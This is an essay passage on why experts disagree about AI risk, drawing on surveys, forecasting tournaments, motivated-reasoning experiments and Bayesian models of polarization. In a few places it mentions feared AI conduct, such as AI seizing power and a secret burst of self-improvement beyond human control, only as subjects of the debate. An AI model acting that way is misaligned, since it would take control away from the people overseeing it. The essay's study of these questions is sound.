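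*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which gives institutions many chances to shape the outcome. Even an AI that could improve its own design would, on this view, face external limits such as regulation and slow-moving organizations. The guide also argues that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that controlling it isn't particularly hard.

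*AI 2027* describes a much faster future, in which AI takes over AI research and then improves rapidly. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the same authors, calls their disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". The project expects this self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years and produce AI capable enough to overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on.

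In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worldview as a "tight bundle" of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence and predictions. They think trying to combine the two views risks inconsistency, and that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong about nearly everything than about a few details. The two sides also disagree about what the cruxes are. Self-improving AI is central for Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, but Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned it in their essay because they don't think it would lead to superintelligence.

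They do agree about the near future. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, authors from both sides listed eleven points of agreement, including:

- AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, faster and more cheaply.
- Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade.
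- It probably won't arrive before 2029.
- Alignment is unsolved, and AIs shouldn't control critical systems.
- Companies should be open about their safety measures, and a secret burst of rapid self-improvement would be dangerous.

The discussion grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and found none. This is encouraging for policy, but it also helps explain why the larger disagreement persists. If both sides expect the same observations for several years, those observations have a likelihood ratio near 1 and shouldn't change either side's view much. A surprise could still favor one view over the other, as could better measurements of what they already dispute, such as how well benchmark scores predict real usefulness.

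### Does one belief support another, or do they come as a package?

Beliefs may go together because one is a reason for another. Someone who expects sudden improvements in AI has reason to think that developers will have little time to make it safe and people will struggle to correct mistakes. Beliefs can also go together because people acquire them together, as Dorst's Nathan expected to do with his views on abortion and guns.

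A person's ratings of the premises may also have a common cause. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the skeptics in the 2023 project typically found theoretical arguments for the risk unpersuasive. Someone with that attitude might give a low rating to every premise that rests on theory, even if none of the premises supports another.

If the links between premises are inferential, evidence about one root question should change a person's overall risk estimate. But if the links are social, her high ratings for six premises may reflect a single judgement adopted from colleagues, so confidence in one premise shouldn't make her more confident in the others.

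The evidence is mixed on whether experts infer some of their beliefs about AI from others or adopt them as a package. Derivative disagreements on the podcast suggest that speakers present their beliefs as connected by reasons, but people can learn the reasons as part of the package. In Field's survey, agreement that some AIs may deserve moral concern correlated little with beliefs about danger. We would expect this if experts relied on inference, because whether an AI's welfare matters has little bearing on whether it will seize power. Yet the safety researchers agreed with that statement more than academics did, by a full point on the five-point scale, as they might if their beliefs came as a package.

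Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. If people who accept the slow economic forecast also accept that AI is easy to control, even though neither claim supports the other, the link is more likely to be social or to have a common cause.

The most direct test would be to change one belief and measure the effect on the others. Researchers could ask people to rate all six premises and predict how each rating would change if they learned that a particular premise was true. They could then give a random half of the participants strong new evidence for that premise. If the links are inferential, the other ratings should change by roughly the amounts people predicted. If the beliefs are a package, the other ratings might not change, or ratings of premises that people had called unrelated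 might change too.

Such an experiment would need many participants, because even inferential links can have small effects. If Maya learned that the first premise was true, her rating of the second would rise only from 60% to 67%. Surveys that asked people about each premise every few months as they entered the field would also help. Beliefs that depend on one another should change in sequence, starting with the one that new evidence bears on. If people absorb a package of beliefs from their colleagues, their ratings should drift towards the group's on every premise, even those for which they have seen no new evidence or arguments.

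## Expertise, scientific literacy and wider disagreement

On several scientific questions in the United States, better-informed people are further apart than everyone else. Lack of knowledge may therefore not be the main reason people disagree about AI risk, because if it were, the best informed should disagree least.

### Surveys of the American public

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. They measured science literacy with eight basic questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and numeracy (skill with quantitative information) with 14 problems. They also measured worldview on two scales. "Hierarchical individualists" accept social ranks and dislike government interference, while "egalitarian communitarians"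 want more equality and collective provision.

On average, people who scored higher on science literacy and numeracy were slightly less concerned about climate change. But concern rose slightly with these scores among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The table gives approximate ratings calculated from the study's regression results. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above average.

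| Risk rated | Science literacy and numeracy | Egalitarian communitarians | Hierarchical individualists | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change | Low | 8.2 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Climate change | High | 8.4 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| Nuclear power | Low | 7.7 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| Nuclear power | High | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

The climate gap is only about a fifth wider among the high scorers, and letting the effect of worldview vary with knowledge raised the share of variation the model explained from just 30% to 31%. On nuclear power, people with more knowledge were less worried in both groups, but this difference was larger among hierarchical individualists, so the gap between the groups was wider among high scorers. Better-informed people can therefore disagree more even when knowledge is correlated with opinion in the same direction in both groups.

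The study compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show that learning science changed anyone's mind. Its high scorers also weren't experts. Only 3% of respondents correctly answered one of the numeracy problems, which was to find the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has a tumor. This takes the same kind of calculation as the doctor's test for Disease 1.

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for the pattern on six topics, using data from the 2006 and 2010 General Social Survey, a large national survey. They ran six tests per topic, checking whether political conservatism and religious fundamentalism each made more difference to people's beliefs among those with more general education, more science education or higher science literacy.

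| Topic | Respondents | Tests showing wider disagreement among the better educated (p < 0.01) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stem cell research | 985 | 5 of 6 |
| Human evolution | 2,058 | 5 of 6 |
| The Big Bang | 2,058 | 4 of 6 |
| Climate change | 141 | 2 of 6 |
| Nanotechnology | 832 | 0 of 6 |
| Genetically modified foods | 835 | 0 of 6 |

Some of the effects were substantial. Among people who had taken science in both high school and college, each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point scale reduced the odds of accepting the Big Bang by a further 24%. For stem cell research, though, each interaction accounted for at most 2% of the variation the other factors left unexplained. The largest such estimate, nearly 10%, was for climate change, but it came from only 141 people.

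Nanotechnology and genetically modified foods were controversial too, but hadn't become part of the wider conflict between political and religious groups. Drummond and Fischhoff also used short tests of knowledge about two of the topics, nanotechnology and the polar regions. Scores were unrelated to polarization, although the climate sample was too small to rule out much. For AI risk, this is a reason not to treat general education and knowledge of the disputed subject as the same thing.

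### The gun-control experiment

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a table of results to interpret. They wanted to see how people handle a particular piece of evidence, which surveys can't show. For some, the table showed whether a skin cream made rashes better or worse, and for others, the same numbers showed whether crime had fallen or risen in cities that banned concealed handguns.

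The correct answer requires comparing proportions. Suppose 200 people who used the cream got better and 80 got worse, while 100 people who didn't use it got better and 20 got worse. Then 71% of those who used it got better, compared with 83% of those who didn't. Someone who compared only 200 with 80, or 200 with 100, would wrongly conclude that the cream works. Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that both shortcuts gave the wrong answer, and swapped the column labels for half the participants, which reversed the correct answer.

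More numerate people did much better on the skin-cream version. On the gun-control version, answers split along political lines, and the split was widest among the most numerate. There, numeracy helped people find the correct answer only when that answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues called this "motivated numeracy" and concluded that people use their skill selectively to reach the answer their political group favors.

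Later attempts to repeat this result have mostly failed. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent team that replicated it, in Australia, six that failed to and three that found mixed results. Two of the original researchers had blamed such failures on small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original researchers confirmed beforehand would be suitable. They used the numbers from the original study, with five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

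People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. This bias was about the same at every level of numeracy. On gun control alone, the bias was 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and 2 points among those above it. This pattern leaned in the opposite direction from the original result, though the difference could have been due to chance. More numerate people did better overall, including when the correct answer didn't suit their politics.

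So political bias in reading data seems fairly robust, at least on some topics, but there is little reason to think that numeracy makes it worse. The bias may not always appear. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* found no significant differences between Democrats and Republicans among 1,114 people given similar problems about the pandemic.

### Defending a position or drawing sharper conclusions

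Kahan and colleagues think the survey pattern arises because skilled people are better at finding support for their group's position and explaining away evidence against it. The alternative explanation is that skilled people are better at working out what follows from what they already believe.

Suppose two camps hold opposite background beliefs, so each new finding moves them in opposite directions, as the safety test worried Ruth and reassured Dan. Everyone starts at 50%, the findings are independent, and each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for one camp and 1/1.5 for the other. People who understand only one finding reach 60% in one camp and 40% in the other, while those who understand five reach 88% and 12%. The better-informed people disagree much more, even though nobody wants a particular answer. If people don't hold opposing background beliefs about a topic, as perhaps with genetically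 modified foods in 2006, knowing more about it won't drive them apart.

Drummond and Fischhoff also suggest that education might raise people's confidence faster than their knowledge, or might teach them which side their group has taken. Neither explanation requires people to be skilled at interpreting evidence. The first would help explain why earlier studies also found more polarization among people who merely *thought* they knew a lot about the climate.

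In the gun-control experiment, prior beliefs could have produced the original result without group loyalty. Suppose a numerate woman is confident that handgun bans reduce crime. If the table shows that crime fell, the shortcut gives the wrong answer, that crime rose. This surprises her, so she checks her working and finds the mistake. If the table shows that crime rose, the shortcut gives the answer she expected, so she has no particular reason to check it. Her numeracy therefore helps mainly when the correct answer agrees with her prior. Checking surprising answers more carefully resembles the closer scrutiny of unwelcome studies that Kelly describes, and can be just as reasonable.

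Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this explanation in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*. They gave people a table about whether Muslim prayer rooms increase support for extremism. Instructions for doing the arithmetic reduced the bias only slightly, but adding percentages to the table reduced it substantially. People seem to rely on their prior beliefs partly because the calculation is difficult. If the bias came from a strong wish to reject the answer, adding percentages should have reduced it less.

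### Separating prior beliefs from political motives

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, point out that most experiments can't tell these explanations apart. Supporters and opponents of gun control belong to different political groups, but they also tend to disagree about whether gun control works, so a difference in their responses could come from either.

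Randomizing the evidence doesn't solve this problem. As Tappin and colleagues argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, changing a study's conclusion from welcome to unwelcome also changes how plausible readers find it.

In three studies, Tappin and colleagues measured people's prior factual beliefs and controlled for them statistically. Political identity still affected how people judged the evidence, but the researchers found no evidence that it had a larger effect on more sophisticated reasoners. Prior beliefs did have a larger effect on more sophisticated reasoners in most of the tests, which is roughly what the explanation based on sharper conclusions predicts.

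Stagnaro and colleagues did not confirm this last finding in a larger sample. People were about 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer matched their prior beliefs, and about 8 points more likely when it matched their politics, but neither effect varied detectably with numeracy. So neither explanation has good experimental support, at least for this task.

Controlling for prior beliefs also has limits. If a person believes that gun bans fail *because* her group does, controlling for that belief removes part of what Kahan and colleagues wanted to measure. Any effect of political identity that remains after the adjustment could reflect other beliefs that nobody asked about, such as how far to trust crime statistics.

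A more direct approach is to compare people with an ideal Bayesian. In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), Tappin and colleagues gave Americans signals of known reliability about politically charged factual questions, and measured their beliefs before and after. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the Bayesian answer, and there was little evidence that they were more politically biased. But the signals were simple, and real evidence about climate change or AI leaves much more room for interpretation.

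### Different kinds of expertise on AI risk

Researchers would have to measure each person's knowledge, risk estimate and worldview to find out whether disagreement over AI risk widens with knowledge in the same way. Nobody appears to have published an analysis that combines all three. Field found that people familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more worried, but that is a difference in average opinion. Those people could still agree with each other more than people unfamiliar with the concepts do.

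Seniority seems to matter little to when researchers expect human-level AI. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, neither seniority nor citation counts predicted their forecasts. This is only indirect evidence about risk estimates, because researchers who agree on the date can still disagree about the danger.

The 2022 tournament allows a comparison between different kinds of expertise. The table shows median estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by each date.

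| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General public | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 8 |

For 2050 and 2100, the AI experts' estimates are close to the public's, while the superforecasters' are well below both. Since the public presumably know least about the subject, these estimates don't simply rise or fall with knowledge. The public's figures are fragile, though, because changing the question format can move such answers by several orders of magnitude.

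The gap between AI experts and superforecasters, measured as a ratio, is widest for the nearest date, 2030. The superforecasters' record on short-range questions is a reason to favor their forecasts for that date, but it does not easily settle the disagreement because it mostly concerns events that are neither very likely nor very unlikely. A forecaster would have to make millions of forecasts at "one in a million" to show that such forecasts are accurate. The AI experts have no comparable record, but they may know of routes to disaster that a generalist would miss.

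More expertise in AI didn't clearly bring more or less agreement. On a logarithmic scale, the AI experts' estimates of AI risk were spread about as widely as the superforecasters'. The estimates of the 15 general experts on existential risk were closer together, and the 14 nuclear experts disagreed slightly more about nuclear risk than about AI. These groups are so small that one or two unusual answers could change the comparison. Still, the results don't suggest that knowing more about a risk reliably makes people disagree more.

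Specialists also give higher estimates than superforecasters for risks other than AI. Nuclear experts put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than ten million people at 5%, while superforecasters put it at 1%. Something peculiar to the AI debate, such as the culture of the safety community, would therefore not explain the whole pattern. Specialists may know more about how things could go wrong, or they may overrate a danger because they study it all day.

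### Who becomes well informed

People also choose what to become expert in. This selection raises the average estimate among those who enter safety work, and it can also widen disagreement among the informed without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 300 researchers are divided equally between estimates of 0.1%, 5% and 50%. Those at either end care more about the dispute, some because they think it urgent and others because they think it a waste of money, so half of them study it closely, compared with a tenth of those in the middle.

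| Estimate | Researchers who studied the dispute | Researchers who didn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 50 | 50 |
| 5% | 10 | 90 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |

The informed researchers now look like two camps, while nearly half of the uninformed are in the middle. A survey would show that knowledge is correlated with polarization, although studying the dispute changed no one's estimate.

Comparisons based on how much respondents say they have thought about AI risk have the same problem, because they may have been worried before they gave it much thought. Controlling for age, field or seniority can't show whether the worry came first, since two people alike in all these respects may have started with very different estimates.

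## Motivated reasoning, incentives and group identity

People on both sides of the dispute over AI risk often explain the other side's view by its motives. Those who are worried say that AI companies profit from dismissing the danger, and those who aren't say that safety organizations depend on alarm. It helps to separate these explanations, because at least four mechanisms are called bias, and each predicts something that the rational models don't.

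### Four mechanisms

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find reasons for it that would seem good to an outsider. This requirement does little to limit the influence of motives on estimates of AI risk, because hardly any present evidence could show that 1% or 30% is wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios.

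The four mechanisms are:

- Wanting a conclusion. A person accepts an argument more readily because she hopes its conclusion is true. Her estimate should then change when her hopes change, even if she learns nothing new about AI.
- Protecting her standing in a group, which Kahan and colleagues call identity-protective cognition. She assesses evidence so that she can go on agreeing with people whose respect she needs. Evidence should persuade her less when accepting it would look disloyal, however reliable she thinks it is.
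- Financial or career interest. Her income or prospects depend on her view. Her estimate should move when her stake does, for instance after she sells her shares.
- Temperament. An anxious person gives a higher estimate than a calm one on the same evidence. She should also overestimate unrelated dangers, including some whose odds are well known.

Wishful thinking can't explain the split by itself. Hardly anyone wants a catastrophe, so wishful thinking would push people toward low estimates, especially those who hope that AI will cure diseases or make them rich. Explaining high estimates by motivated reasoning requires some other motive, such as a sense of mission. Belonging to a small group that is trying to save the world is flattering, and the group would matter less if the world were safe.

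Identity-protective cognition is most plausible for ordinary citizens. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but she can lose friends over it, so agreeing with her group serves her well even if the group is wrong. An AI expert's opinion may influence policy, which gives her more reason to be accurate. But the expert also has more to lose by dissenting if her colleagues, employer and funders all take the same side.

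Temperament can influence a person's risk estimate without any motive. A subjective Bayesian could treat an anxious person's high starting estimate as a coherent prior. Critics could still say that the prior isn't defensible, but they couldn't accuse the person of updating badly.

### Who gains from high and low estimates

Financial interests may bias people towards low estimates of the risk. Axios describes leading AI companies as under pressure from shareholders and investors to build quickly, and suggests that stock-market listings could add to that pressure. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that several new super PACs, American campaign groups with no limit on their spending, aim to elect legislators who are inclined to avoid regulating AI. People who want to avoid regulation have a reason to want the public to think the risk is small.

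Critics of high estimates also point to money. Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part in the survey, told Scientific American that people were using vague talk of apocalypse as a "smokescreen" to distract from urgent present problems. The magazine also reported that AI Impacts has received funding from Effective Altruism Funds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as its funders, and both also fund work on reducing AI risk.

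Funders like these may influence which questions a survey asks, but they probably have less effect on the answers. AI Impacts paid participants and limited what the invitation revealed about the subject. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, so few can have had careers that depended on alarm. The median risk estimate was still 5%, and AI Impacts got similar medians from four versions of the question, with one as high as 10%. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, but they may have thought about it more because they were already worried.

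Companies might also gain from *high* estimates, since a technology that could end the world must be powerful, and powerful technology attracts investors. This makes explanations based on company interests hard to test. Dario Amodei puts the risk at 10% to 25%, and critics can accuse him of advertising Anthropic's business. If he said the risk was negligible, they could accuse him of protecting it. His estimate therefore doesn't support an explanation that fits both answers equally well.

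### Estimates and employers

If financial interest shapes people's views, researchers in industry should be less worried than academics, who know the same technology but usually have less money at stake. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* allows a rough comparison. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
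| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The large gaps are between safety researchers and everyone else. People in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but less likely to think that safety work wastes time. Neither result is strong evidence, because the industry averages seem to come from about 14 people. The difference of 0.3 on whether the risks are overstated is smaller than its standard error of about 0.35.

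The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is much larger. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as the financial explanation predicts. But they were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7%, compared with 4% of others). And 43% of them thought AI companies should need explicit permission to train on people's text and images, close to the 47% of academics. Such a rule would be expensive for AI companies, so people in industry don't simply say whatever suits their employers.

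"Industry" here means any firm, and there is very little evidence about the few companies that build the most advanced models. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts on AI risk, only nine of whom said they worked at one of those companies. Nobody appears to have published people's risk estimates alongside how much equity they hold. Even if estimates clearly differed by employer, that wouldn't show that money had changed anyone's mind, since people who think AI is dangerous may refuse to build it.

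Wishes, like interests, are hard to separate from beliefs. In Field's survey, people who wanted human-level AI soon tended to agree that we can always turn AIs off (an average of 3.4), while those who never wanted it disagreed (1.8). The first group may believe this because they want the technology, but thinking that AI is easy to turn off is also a good reason to want it sooner.

*Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) provides a better test of wishful thinking, with answers from 2,199 US-based scientists who had published on AI. If they judged AI by how much they liked it, those who expected large benefits should have expected small harms. But their ratings of the benefits accounted for less than 1% of the variation in their ratings of the risks. The largest group, 41% of the sample, expected both large benefits and large risks.

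### Politics

More conservative scientists in Bao's survey saw slightly smaller risks and slightly larger benefits. A difference of one standard deviation in ideology went with a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation in perceived risks and benefits. Adding political views and attitudes to scientific authority to the model explained less than five percentage points more of the variation in perceived risk. The questions covered inequality, liberty, jobs and concentrated power, which are familiar political subjects, but not extinction. Bao finished the study before ChatGPT was released.

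Alignment researchers lean left. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that about 55% of some 125 respondents called themselves progressive, and only four called themselves conservative. Academics also lean left, but many of them are skeptical about AI catastrophe, so party politics poorly explains why the two groups differ.

Group loyalty could still matter without following political party lines. Field writes that the online debate has begun to turn tribal, with people calling each other "doomers" and "accelerationists". This is an impression of how people argue, and no study published through 2026 seems to have measured AI experts' loyalty to either camp and compared it with their estimates of extinction risk.

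There is more evidence about the public, and it doesn't show a strong partisan divide. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that AI is not a polarized issue among American adults, although trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differs by party. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists*, which draws on a panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025, found that ideology predicted views of climate scientists much better than views of AI scientists. The public could become more divided if the parties take opposite sides on regulation. Evidence about the public also doesn't explain what divides the experts.

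### Personality

AE Studio reports that alignment researchers score higher than the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions, and suggests that this sensitivity may help draw people to the subject. But the survey didn't include AI researchers who aren't worried, who are the relevant comparison group. Other data show that male effective altruists, whose community overlaps with alignment research, score lower than average on neuroticism, so even the direction of any difference is uncertain.

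*What governs attitudes towards AI* reports surveys of 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers taking an online master's degree in computer science. General risk aversion, individualism, egalitarianism and skepticism about technology helped to predict their attitudes. But the questions were about using and governing AI in six areas of policy, and someone can be cautious about those uses without giving a high estimate of extinction risk.

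Values may have more effect on what people want to do about the risk than on how large they think it is. Cameron Berg, who worked on the AE Studio survey, reports that the most useful predictor of whether alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI was their score on valuing liberty. Two people who both put the risk at 20% could still disagree about a pause because they value liberty differently.

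Researchers could test the role of temperament directly with an inexpensive survey. They would ask experts to estimate a dozen unrelated risks with known frequencies, such as dying in a plane crash, and check whether those who overestimate these risks also give high estimates for AI.

### Warnings that cost something

Some people have given up money or a job to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him his equity. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' vested equity. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon wrote, "No other human activity poses this level of danger," according to Axios. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested.

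Financial interest doesn't explain these warnings well, and the warnings are good evidence that the people who gave them were sincere. They are weaker evidence that the danger is real, because a sense of mission or the respect of other safety researchers could motivate the same sacrifice. Employees who decide that the danger is small also have no reason to resign over it, so whatever the true risk, the news will contain more warnings than reassurances from people who made a sacrifice to give them.

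### Loyalty or trust

If most people in a group share an opinion, they may be afraid to disagree, or they may have good reasons to trust each other. In O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations, scientists split into camps that ignore each other's results, although none of them cares about belonging to a camp. A survey that finds a strong link between people's community and their estimates of AI risk therefore can't show whether the link comes from loyalty or trust.

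An experiment could test whether a safety researcher agrees with a colleague because she trusts his judgement or because she wants to stay on good terms with him. Suppose she learns that he has a poor forecasting record. She should move away from his estimate if she had trusted his judgement, but not if she only wanted to stay on good terms. Promising her that no colleague will see her answer gives her no information about AI, so it should change her answer only if she was worried about her standing.

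People have speculated about such effects among AI experts, but there is no good data. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a forum post, wondered whether its figures differed from those of another survey partly because of publicity and partly because respondents knew that the surveyor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism. Randomly assigning people to answer publicly or anonymously would at least show whether publicity affects their answers.

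A survey by AE Studio asked alignment researchers for their own views and for their guesses about what the community believed. They generally didn't expect human-level AI within five years, but wrongly guessed that the community did. If they had adopted what they took to be the group's view, out of loyalty or trust, their two answers should have matched. The mismatch hints that they hadn't, though this result is about timing, not risk. They may still have been reluctant to disagree in public, which would help explain why they misjudged each other.

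### What a motive shows about a belief

Even if critics showed that a skeptic's low estimate served her employer's interests, it wouldn't follow that the risk was high or that the evidence for her view was weak. For example, drug companies have an interest in concluding that their drugs work, and some of those drugs do work.

A speaker's motives affect how much their statement should change a listener's mind. Suppose company researchers, under pressure to be reassuring, would call the risk low 98% of the time if it were low and 80% of the time if it were high. Independent researchers would be right 90% of the time in either case. The table shows how the confidence of a listener who starts out 10% confident that the risk is high would change.

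| Speaker | Listener's credence after "the risk is low" | Listener's credence after "the risk is high" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company researcher | 8% | 53% |
| Independent researcher | 1% | 50% |

The company researcher's reassurance is almost worthless as evidence, but her warning, like the unexpected advice that Myers values, is slightly stronger evidence than an independent researcher's. This advantage disappears if companies gain from advertising how dangerous their products are. If a safety organization benefits from alarm, its reassurances are stronger evidence than its warnings.

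Suppose the listener mistook the company researcher for an independent one and lowered her estimate to 1%. When she discovers the mistake, she should go back up to 8%, but not above the 10% she started with. Exposing a motive can cancel someone's testimony, but it doesn't turn the testimony into evidence for the opposite view. To cancel it completely, critics would have to show that the skeptic would have said the same thing whatever the evidence, which takes much more than showing that the skeptic had something to gain. The surveys of AI experts don't come close to showing this for either side.

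Arguments and experiments don't depend on anyone's word in the same way. If the skeptic publishes an argument that others can check, or an experiment they can repeat, her motives don't make it weaker. But they can still affect what she leaves out. A company that ran ten safety tests and published only the two that went well would mislead its readers even if both tests were sound, and so would a safety group that published only the failures.

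## Whether Bayesian explanations of polarization can be tested

A theorist can show that two people could have diverged rationally by describing just one coherent set of background beliefs that would drive them apart. Showing that they actually did so requires evidence that they held those beliefs and that the beliefs produced the change. Most of the models show only that rational divergence was possible, and critics suspect that a Bayesian can always show this.

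### The flexibility objection

Suppose a forecaster's credence moves from p to q after she reads a report. The change is Bayesian if, for her, the report had a likelihood ratio of

[q/(1−q)] ÷ [p/(1−p)].

Such a ratio exists whenever p and q are strictly between 0 and 1. If she rises from 20% to 35%, it is about 2.2. If the same report had lowered her to 10%, it would have been about 0.44. A theorist who chooses her background beliefs after seeing the change can fit either response, or a long series of changes by choosing a ratio for each one. Bayes' rule excludes very little beyond a credence rising from zero or rising after every possible result. The second restriction is hard to check because usually only one result occurs, so nobody sees how she would have reacted to the other.

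*Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) gives examples of this from outside the study of polarization. One model explained why objects seem to move more slowly at low contrast by assuming that people expect slow movement, though its creators had no direct evidence for that prior. When other researchers found that fast objects can seem to move faster at low contrast, defenders of the approach replied that a different prior could fit that too. In soccer, goalkeepers usually dive before a penalty kick, although they would save more by waiting. Economists called diving optimal, arguing that goalkeepers feel worse about a goal if they stood still. The economists could have called waiting optimal too if goalkeepers had done that instead.

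Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) reply in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* by distinguishing the Bayesian framework from specific Bayesian models. They say that no experiment could refute the framework, but that the same is true of the germ theory of disease. Specific models make predictions that can fail, they argue, and rival kinds of model, such as neural networks, have just as many adjustable parts.

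This reply is fair to Bayesian psychology in general, but it doesn't help much with polarization. Griffiths and colleagues say that Bayesian modellers rarely try to show that people are optimal, and agree that anyone who does needs strong constraints on the assumptions, such as priors measured separately. Anyone who says that a group polarized rationally is claiming this kind of optimality. In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) also worry that another set of priors and likelihoods might fit the same data equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence that people hold the beliefs in the model. They say they never accused Bayesian models of having more adjustable parts than others.

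### Asking for likelihoods first

The most direct remedy is to ask people what they believe before they see the evidence. Before the safety test, a researcher could ask Ruth how likely a pass is if catastrophe is coming and how likely it is otherwise. Her answers would be 84% and 62%, which imply that a pass should raise her credence from 40% to 47%. If she reports 60% after a pass, she has treated it as having a likelihood ratio of 2.25 instead of the 1.35 implied by her answers. Her answers also imply that she should become less worried if the model fails, so she can't later treat that result as bad news too.

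To test a Bayesian explanation of polarization, researchers need to know people's actual priors as well as their likelihoods. In Gelpí and colleagues' disease experiment, the chart implied a starting credence of 65% in the favored class, but participants began at 72% on average. The researchers therefore compared their models' predictions with how far participants moved from their own starting points. In the second study, participants also brought in outside opinions. Before seeing any test results, liberals and moderates were more inclined to blame human activity for acidic lakes and soil than the cover story warranted.

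If someone's actual update didn't match the likelihoods she stated, that would refute the explanation that her background beliefs produced it, but it wouldn't show that she had a motive. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. A motive becomes more likely if someone overreacts only to evidence she welcomes.

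A mismatch between someone's credence and the credence implied by her stated success rate would not refute Dorst's theory. Haley can say beforehand that she finds half the words, which implies a credence of 1/3 that there is a word after every failed search, and still have a credence of 2/3 when she has missed one. But the theory also predicts when the mismatch should occur, and Dorst's experiment was inconclusive on that prediction.

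The method also has a loophole, because people can state likelihoods that suit them and then update perfectly on figures they had no good reason to accept.

### Movement and uncertainty

A second test needs no knowledge of anyone's likelihoods, only a record of how their credences changed. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that a Bayesian who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be learning something. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in her credence, and uncertainty by p(1−p), which is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian,

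expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty.

If she eventually learns the answer, her uncertainty ends at zero, so her expected movement equals p(1−p) for her starting credence p.

For example, suppose someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will land heads. Her initial probability is 25%, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

| Tosses | Chance | Her credence in two heads | Movement |
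| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, heads | 25% | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails first | 50% | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Average | | | 0.1875 |

Movement need not equal the fall in uncertainty in any single sequence of beliefs, but the two are equal on average for someone who satisfies Reflection. When a belief goes from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). Reflection requires q to equal p on average, so this difference averages zero. The difference is positive when the belief moves towards 50%, so someone whose beliefs move too much on average tends to drift back towards 50%.

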